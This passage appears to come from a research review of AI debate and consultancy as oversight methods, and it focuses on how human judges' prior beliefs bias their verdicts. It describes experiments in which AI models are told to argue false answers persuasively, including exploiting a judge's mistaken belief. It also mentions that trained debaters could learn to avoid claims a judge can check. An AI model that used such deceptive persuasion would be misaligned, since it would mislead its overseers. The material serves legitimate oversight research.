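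The table still shows a hint of disconfirmation bias. When the consultant disagreed with the judge, true cases succeeded 24 percentage points more often than false ones (75% against 51%). When the consultant agreed, the gap was only 9 points (90% against 81%). So judges seem to have been better at telling good cases from bad ones when they disliked the conclusion, as the card experiments by Dawson and colleagues would suggest.

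This evidence is weak, though. Nearly everyone stayed with a consultant who agreed with them, which limits how large a gap could appear in that case. The researchers also couldn't control which claims people got wrong at the start, and those may be the claims for which the false argument sounds most convincing. With about 80 to 140 sessions per case, several from each judge, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

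### What an opponent changes

In a debate, the judge always hears someone argue against her first answer. The more confident judges were in a wrong first answer, the less often they corrected it. They switched to the right answer in 61.5% of cases when their confidence was low, 50.0% when it was moderate and 33.3% when it was strong. Strongly confident judges who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one in 13.1% of cases.

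An honest consultant, alone with a judge who was wrong, changed her mind 75% of the time. An honest debater, competing with a dishonest one who told the judge she had been right all along, succeeded between a third and three fifths of the time. Part of the difference may come from the change of judges between the two protocols, but the lower rate in debate makes sense, because a judge who wants to keep her answer can use the dishonest debater's objections instead of having to think of her own.

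Facing an opponent hurts the dishonest side more than the honest one. The dishonest consultant changed the minds of 51% of the judges who were initially right. The dishonest debater can have changed the minds of at most about a quarter of such judges, given the small rise in accuracy during the debates and the low correction rates. So debate seems to help mainly by making it harder to talk people out of true beliefs. An honest consultant is better than a debate at talking people out of false beliefs, but nobody overseeing an AI system knows in advance whether the consultant is honest.

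Strong confidence made judges less likely to correct a wrong answer, which is reasonable if they had good grounds for being sure. Accuracy also depends on how often judges give up right answers. Strongly confident judges were about 2.5 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. Under the checking model in the previous section, debate helps such judges only if fewer than about 72% of them were right to begin with.

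The study can't show how the judges reached these verdicts, because its main measures are answers, confidence and changes of mind. Sessions lasted about eleven minutes on average, but that doesn't show how long a judge spent on each debater, and the results don't separate challenges to the honest debater from challenges to the dishonest one. Judges had to write at least 50 characters in every round, so researchers could get a better measure by counting the objections to each side in those replies, as Edwards and Smith did with their students' lists of thoughts.

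The researchers had two AI models classify the tactics that the AI systems used in each session. Both classifications showed debaters presenting conflicting evidence on about 67% of the claims, compared with 43 to 56% for consultants. So the debaters pointed out some of the faults on both sides for the judge. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare.

### Weaker opinions and a newer model

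The clearest test since then comes from Carro and colleagues, who chose subjects on which people have only a vague opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. About half the judges held the false general belief. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

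Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments for both sides, without knowing what the judge believed. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist, so the government had only paid for research. A judge who thinks no such aircraft ever flew would find that reply reasonable, because it uses her own belief as evidence.

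The 16-point rise in accuracy mentioned in the previous section came from 92 judges. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing their answers, either with other people or with two AI systems. Their answers before the discussion test debate equally well. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges who switched | Right judges who switched |
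|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, later discussion with people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, later discussion with AI systems | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48% | 59% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Across all 324 people, debate raised accuracy by about ten points, not sixteen. The first group also started below 50%, so people who changed their answers at random would have improved slightly. Ten points is therefore the better estimate. That is still a real gain, and somewhat larger than the seven points in the COVID-19 study.

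The consultancy row shows how easily one AI system can change people's minds on a subject they know little about. Judges switched about equally often whether they had been right or wrong, so the consultant's arguments changed verdicts regardless of which answer was true. If half the judges met a consultant who disagreed with them, as the design implies, and no judge switched after meeting one who agreed, then about 85% of the judges who met disagreement switched. The true rate is probably lower, because some people change their answer for no clear reason.

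The comparison between the last two rows matches the COVID-19 study. Judges who started out right switched less often after a debate than after hearing a consultant (16% against 44%). Judges who started out wrong switched no more often after a debate (35% against 41%), and about two thirds of them still agreed with the dishonest debater at the end.

The results are similar when the judges are sorted by their general belief. Among the 143 whose general belief was false, 28% chose the right specific statement before the debate and 44% afterwards. Among the 181 whose general belief was true, 65% chose it before and 70% afterwards. Both groups moved toward the truth, and those with the false belief moved further, so there is no sign that the groups grew further apart. But more than half of the judges with the false belief still sided with the dishonest debater after the debate. Training with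 those judges alone would reward lying slightly more often than honesty.

Most of the judges had weak beliefs, with an average confidence of about 58 out of 100 before the arguments. Judges who started with less confidence seem to have gained about four points more from debate, but that could have been chance. The researchers picked unfamiliar topics partly to see what debate does for people with weak prior beliefs, so we can't learn much from the results about a judge who has cared about the question for years. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

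To test whether the debates changed the general belief or only the answer to one question, the researchers asked another group of 89 people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, might be asked about an accident in 2000. In this group, 58% answered correctly, almost the same share as among those asked about the statement they had just read. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the correction spread to related questions. But the result was not reliably better than guessing (the interval runs from 49% to 67%), and people had got 51% right on the first question. The effect may be real, but this sample is too small to show it.

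After debates, judges' more confident verdicts were more often right. In the two groups without AI discussion partners, about 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those in which the judge rated her confidence at 75 or more. An AI developer could therefore discard the less confident verdicts and train on the rest, although a threshold of 85 would leave only about 28% of the verdicts. Judges who instead heard a consultant argue one side unopposed became 16 points more confident, a larger rise than in any debate group, while their accuracy fell slightly.

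Majority votes helped, but they didn't remove the effect of a shared belief. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. In half of the groups, most people held the false general belief, and the majority verdict was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. In groups where most people held the true belief, it rose from 67% to 83%. Weighting each vote by confidence made little difference. People who discussed their answers were no more accurate afterwards.

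Judges can also start to favor one side during the debate itself. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, judges had no opinion about the culprit beforehand, but they were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each had a fixed speaking order, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were harder.

### AI systems as stand-ins for biased judges

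Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to use AI systems that behave like them, as in the plan for a debate-based safety case. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the people in their study and had it judge the debates. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's beliefs and 77.3% of the time when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

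So telling the debaters what the judge believed did no harm, at least with these models. This is mild evidence against the concern that a dishonest debater would benefit more than an honest one from knowing the judge's opinions. But the judge was a model that had been trained on a lot of text about COVID-19 and was only playing a skeptic. A real skeptic believes that vaccines don't work and may not know the facts that contradict this.

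The persona judges agreed only modestly with the people they imitated. In debates they gave the same verdict 66% of the time, but two judges with accuracies of about 78% and 70% would agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes were independent. The personas therefore reproduced very little of which claims particular people get wrong, which a stand-in would need to copy. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges slightly more often (68%, compared with 58% expected by chance). The personas made the model noticeably more like the people only in consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52% to 65%.

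Carro and colleagues used a similar method with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which they instructed to hold either the true or the false general belief, and got nearly the opposite result. Debate moved the model slightly further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, whereas the accuracy of people with a false general belief had risen from 28% to 44%. The model's shift resembles attitude polarization, which researchers have mostly failed to find in people.

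Other models behaved differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to hold the false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that these demands may have been hard for models to reconcile, so some apparent stubbornness may come from following the first instruction.

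Compared with people, the AI skeptics were more accurate in one study and far harder to correct in the other. Neither set of AI judges could safely replace people who actually hold false beliefs in tests of debate.

### When the judge knows what the AI system thinks

A judge may also lean toward an answer because the AI system she is checking gave it. In the experiments above, researchers assigned the answers that AI systems argued for, so a judge who always deferred to a consultant would have been right only half the time. In practice, an evaluator often sees the system's own answer and knows that the system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested this situation in two studies with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023.

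In the first experiment, 192 people answered hard questions with two possible answers. The model got 75% of these right when asked directly, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always correct. People gave a probability for each answer, chatted freely with the model, and gave their probabilities again. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both answers, based on an older idea from psychology that making people consider the opposite conclusion reduces bias. The researchers also varied whether good answers earned extra money.

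Showing people both arguments improved their accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. Someone who always copies the model scores 75%, so a method for overseeing it has to keep most of those correct answers while catching some of the errors. On 100 such questions, adding 12 percentage points of accuracy on the 25 that the model got wrong would gain three correct answers, and losing 4 points on the other 75 would cancel that gain.

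Even so, the result fits biased scrutiny. A judge who trusts a wrong model has little reason to look for the flaw in its argument until she reads the opposing one. When errors are rare but disastrous, catching more wrong answers may justify some lost accuracy elsewhere, but a study that scores every question equally can't show that.

The same researchers also reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. That result had suggested that people can cross-examine a model and catch its mistakes. But on questions testing factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the chatbot when they didn't. This involves no real checking, and it works only while people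 know things that the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models improve. People may also have had longer conversations about the harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

In the second study, people read long answers written by GPT-4 and then researched them online. One group also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

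That is worrying for anyone who hopes people will look things up. If the searches had been a fair test, confidence should have risen for correct answers and fallen for wrong ones. People may have looked for pages that supported what they had just read, which is confirmation bias in the narrow sense used here. They may also have read pages on both sides and more readily accepted those that supported the answer, or found that most details in a long answer were true and assumed the rest were too. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of which pages people opened and how long they spent on each.

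All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, which probably matters for consultancy. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment led by Akbir Khan in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. A current model arguing alone for a false answer would probably persuade more judges than GPT-4o did. In a debate both sides would be stronger, so the effect on the judge is harder to predict. The models in these experiments were also following an instruction to argue for the wrong answer, so the results don't show how human judges would do against a model trained for a long time to win debates.

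## What makes people check both sides more evenly

Asking people to be fair seems to do little to make them check both sides evenly. Taber and Lodge told their students to set their feelings aside, and the students still rated arguments on their own side higher. The request doesn't tell people what to do. A reader who has found three faults in an opposing study and none in an agreeable one may feel that she has been fair, because she is unaware of the faults she missed. People also tend to think that prior beliefs sway others but not themselves, as participants did in *Bias in bias recognition*.

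### Imagining the opposite result

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 people, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test their impression of someone's personality. Someone who suspects that a new colleague is shy, for example, may ask only questions to which a shy person would say yes. The researchers got some people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more.

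*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024), a review of ways to reduce bias, explains that considering the opposite with a research report means imagining that the study had found the reverse and asking whether that would change how good you think it is. This may work by creating the conflict with your beliefs that normally makes you look for objections. A supporter of the death penalty who imagines that a welcome study had found the reverse has a reason to look for faults, and any fault she finds in the method applies to the real study too.

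A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result. If it did, a plain request to be unbiased should have worked at least as well, because it makes the desired behavior more obvious.

Axt and To report that thinking of an opposing possibility has also reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along. But the strategy may work without making people find more faults. They may settle on an answer between the two possibilities, or feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. Either would shrink a gap in ratings, but a judge who went from 80% to 65% sure would still give the same verdict. Or people may judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. That could change a verdict, but it could also make a judge surer of her own answer if she struggles to imagine the other one. In one experiment in the review, thinking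 about an alternative helped only when people found it believable.

Later studies have found limited benefits. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* examined anchoring, the pull of an initial figure on later judgments. Among people who had seen a supplier's high past score, those who had considered the opposite were somewhat less likely to want to use the supplier again (68.2% against 73.5%), but they rated its service about the same as those who had not.

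Instruction alone also doesn't seem to teach people to consider the opposite. In *‘Consider the Opposite’* (van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020), 132 university students took a test for confirmation bias, and most then watched a video about the strategy. Some also practiced it, with or without feedback on their answers. Students who got feedback did better on later confirmation bias problems than those who didn't, but no group did better on problems involving other biases. The need for feedback limits how far developers could train debate judges, because they can give feedback only on questions whose answers they already know.

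### Money and having to explain oneself

There is only weak evidence that paying people for right answers helps, according to Axt and To. Payment can work when people know what to do but aren't making the effort, so it should help if they accept agreeable arguments out of laziness. It can fail or even backfire when they don't know the right approach. Two experiments in *Reducing the causal illusion* offered people money, either before they began learning about a treatment or just before they judged it. The money didn't reduce their tendency to see an effect that wasn't there.

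Hutmacher and colleagues point out that someone can strongly want both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer. Paying people for accuracy may therefore strengthen the first wish without weakening the second. A paid reader might use her extra effort to find more faults in the argument she already dislikes.

Researchers have also offered bonuses to people who check AI answers. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy. But the bonus rewarded how well they questioned the chatbot, not their own answers. A participant earned it only if an AI system imitating their approach became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions, which nobody achieved.

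In their second study, people researched the AI system's answers online in two waves, and only the second wave could earn $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 per question. Among people who had no AI-written guidance for their research, both waves got 74% right. The researchers also changed the instructions between waves, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bonus, but it gives no sign that the bonus helped.

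Having to justify a judgment to others has worked better. Axt and To describe an experiment in which groups chose someone to work at a home for adolescents convicted of crimes. Groups considered more of the applicants' 16 attributes, and considered them more consistently, when they expected to write a letter explaining how they had decided. In a more recent study of financial decisions, people who expected to justify their process searched more thoroughly and made better decisions. One possible reason is that expecting questions makes people more critical of their own thinking.

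Taber and Lodge's students were still biased even though they expected to explain the controversy to others. They didn't expect to defend their rating of each argument, which would have given them more reason to ask whether they had checked both sides. But people who must defend a rating could also just think up reasons for the one they have already given, or choose one they expect their audience to like.

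### Affirming an unrelated value

If people resist an argument because it threatens their sense of who they are, making them feel secure in some other way first might help. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested this approach, called self-affirmation, in three experiments with students who held strong views on the death penalty or abortion.

In the first, 72 students believed they were taking part in a study of memory. Half wrote about experiences in which a trait or value they prized, such as their sense of humor, had mattered. The rest listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the previous 48 hours. All read a four-page invented report against their view of the death penalty. Students who had written about a value responded more favorably to the report and its writers. But their attitudes to the death penalty changed about as much as the other students'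 did (1.74 points against 1.56 on a 13-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance).

The researchers suspected that writing about a value hadn't been affirming enough. In the second experiment, they told half of the 80 students that they had scored in the top 5% on a test of reading other people's feelings. This time the affirmed students changed their attitudes more than the others, by 1.93 points against 1.25 on a seven-point scale. About 62% of them moved two points or more toward the report, compared with about 40% of the others.

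In the third experiment, 64 students read a transcript of a debate in which Eric argued for abortion rights and Mike argued against them. They wrote about a value only after reading it, just before rating the debaters. Students who wrote about their most important value preferred the debater on their own side by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale, while those who wrote about an unimportant value preferred him by 1.74 points.

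Most of this change was in how students rated the side they agreed with. Affirmed students rated the debater who agreed with them lower than other students did (5.76 against 6.17), while their slightly higher rating of his opponent could have been due to chance. The researchers were surprised, and suggested that praising a persuasive ally takes less effort than criticizing a persuasive opponent. A debate judge would need the same change, since she tends to overlook faults on the side she likes.

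But the students may only have been less inclined to praise their own side, without having found any faults. They wrote about their values after reading the debate, so the exercise can't have changed how they read it. The effect also seemed to come mainly from students who supported abortion rights, and the samples were small.

Even if affirmation reliably made people more open, it wouldn't make a judge more accurate. In the first two experiments, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read reports with opposite findings, and affirmation made both groups more receptive to the report they read. A judge who starts out right could become more receptive to the dishonest debater. No published experiment on AI debate has tried affirmation.

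### Letting other people find the faults

Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests a different remedy, which is to have people who disagree discuss the question together, without trying to make each person less biased. If each person looks for faults mainly in arguments they dislike, the group should find the faults on both sides. The experiment by Trouche and colleagues fits this idea. When people thought their own argument was a stranger's, they rejected it more often if it was bad than if it was good.

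Group discussion makes people check both sides more evenly only if the members disagree. If 80% of people share a belief, three people chosen at random will all be on the same side 52% of the time. When that happens, none of them has much reason to check the answer they share.

Researchers have tested only one of these remedies, group discussion, on people who had just read AI debates. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people were no more accurate after discussing their answers with others. Perhaps the debaters had already raised the objections that group members would have raised. If so, discussion might be more useful after a consultancy, where the judges have heard only one side.

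### Changing how a debate judge works

The simplest remedy that could be built into the judging procedure is to record what the judge thinks before the debate starts. In their 2025 study of AI debaters, Carro and colleagues suggested measuring judges' prior beliefs to see whether debate offsets them, and the studies with human judges did record a first answer. The next step would be to have someone recheck verdicts that match the judge's first answer, but nobody has tested this yet.

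The published counts suggest this would be worthwhile. Among the 324 people in the three debate groups of Carro and colleagues, 70% of the 83 who changed their answer ended up right, compared with 55% of the 241 who kept theirs. The researchers had chosen questions on which people started out right about half the time, so the gap might shrink or reverse on questions people understand better.

Recording people's answers beforehand can also reveal misplaced confidence. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session gained about twice as much confidence from a consultant as from a debate (20.0% against 9.9%). Without the first answers, researchers could not tell that these judges had become more confident in a mistake they already held.

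Before the debate, a judge could also write down what evidence would change her mind. The nurse who thinks emergency rooms are busier at full moon might ask for a year of full-moon nights compared with other nights on the same weekdays. She could then judge the dishonest debater's three full moons by that standard. Axt and To report that committing to criteria in advance eliminated gender bias in a hiring task, but using this method in AI debates is only a proposal. A judge who has put her opinion in writing may also feel bound to defend it.

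#### Writing an objection to each side

A judge who had to write the strongest objection to each side before ruling would check the case she favored at least once. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) similarly had people list reasons for and against each of two answers before choosing one. They suspected that people become overconfident because they focus on evidence for their chosen answer and disregard evidence against it. Axt and To describe an experiment in which people became less overconfident after listing reasons why their answers might be wrong.

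Instructions can also change what people look for. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, instructions to look for disproof seem to have influenced the steps participants proposed for a police investigation. But the researchers who sorted these steps into types often disagreed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

This too is only a proposal for AI debates. The judges in the COVID-19 study had to write a reply in every round, but they didn't have to object to both sides.

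The cost is more spurious objections to sound arguments. Take the invented judge from the earlier model, who finds the flaw in a false case half the time and raises a spurious objection to a sound one 30% of the time. Suppose she checks each case once, and changes her answer only if she has an objection to her own side and none to the other. If she started with the true answer, she will wrongly abandon it 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). If she started with the false one, she will correctly abandon it 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7). The table shows how often she would be right overall, and what would happen if she raised fewer spurious objections:

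| Right before checking | Right after, with 30% spurious objections | Right after, with 10% spurious objections |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% |

If 30% of objections are spurious, checking both sides evenly helps only judges who are right less than 70% of the time to begin with. If 10% are spurious, it helps anyone who is right less than 90% of the time. So helping judges recognize bad objections may be as important as making them look for more. Judges should also be free to write that they found no good objection, because requiring one will produce bad ones.

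A similar drawback appeared when Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers. Those people caught more of the AI system's errors, but they also became more doubtful about a system that was usually right, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall. They scored 0.376 on a measure of how far probabilities fall from the truth, compared with 0.329 for people who hadn't seen both arguments.

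Warning judges about their bias could make them overcorrect. According to research cited in *Reactance to Transgressors*, people often do this when they learn that something may be biasing them, because they can't easily tell how large the bias is.

#### Equal time and opposite judges

A debate program could also make the judge spend equal time on each side, such as by keeping each speech on screen for a fixed period. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI debates. It would remove the gap in reading time that Edwards and Smith found, but a judge could still spend a full minute on a congenial speech just agreeing with it. A short limit might even out her scrutiny by leaving her too little time to criticize either side. Equal time also isn't ideal in the earlier model, where a judge who could make only a few checks did best by using them on the congenial case.

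Another untested proposal is to give each debate to two judges with opposite prior beliefs and use only the verdicts on which they agree. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 70% of judges with a true general belief chose the right answer after a debate, compared with 44% of those with a false one. If their mistakes were independent, a pair with one judge of each kind would agree in roughly 48% of debates and be right in roughly 65% of those, compared with 57% for a single judge equally likely to be of either kind. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both judges read the same debate and could be misled by the same false argument.

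Pairing judges who disagree might have a larger effect on training, because a debater that must convince both can't win just by taking the side one of them already believes. But the developer would need to find people on both sides, and on some questions nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

Language models that play judges with opposite beliefs don't yet solve this problem. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4's shifts toward its two assigned beliefs canceled out in the overall average, so anyone looking only at that average would have concluded that debate had no effect.

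#### One fault the judge can check

The honest debater could also focus on a single fault in the case the judge favors, one she can verify herself, such as the dates of the nurse's full moons. The judge then has only one point to check.

Some evidence suggests that giving people counterarguments works. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people read about a research study and then learned that the researchers had invented it. People often keep believing a finding even after learning this. Some participants had to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion, while others received three ready-made ones and took time to consider them. The paper's full title lists providing ready-made counterarguments as one of the effective methods.

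AI debaters already rebut each other, but none of the experiments with human judges limited the honest debater to a single fault that could be checked. The closest test is the second study by Recchia and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave some people a list of things to research about its own answer. One task was to choose the better translation of a sentence into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 suggested looking up the two words that differed between the options, but it also listed four lower-priority points. People with such lists got 73% of the questions right, and people without them got 74%.

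The lists may have failed because they didn't identify a fault. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one of its six suggestions was likely to lead people toward the right answer, but often fewer than half of them were. GPT-4 also wrote the lists without being told that its answer was wrong. An honest debater would know which claim was false and could point to it. The dishonest debater could make an accusation too, but a false one should fail once the judge looks it up.

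That requires letting the judge look things up, which the COVID-19 study didn't allow. The false case must also contain a claim she can check, and a debater trained long enough against such judges would learn to avoid checkable claims.
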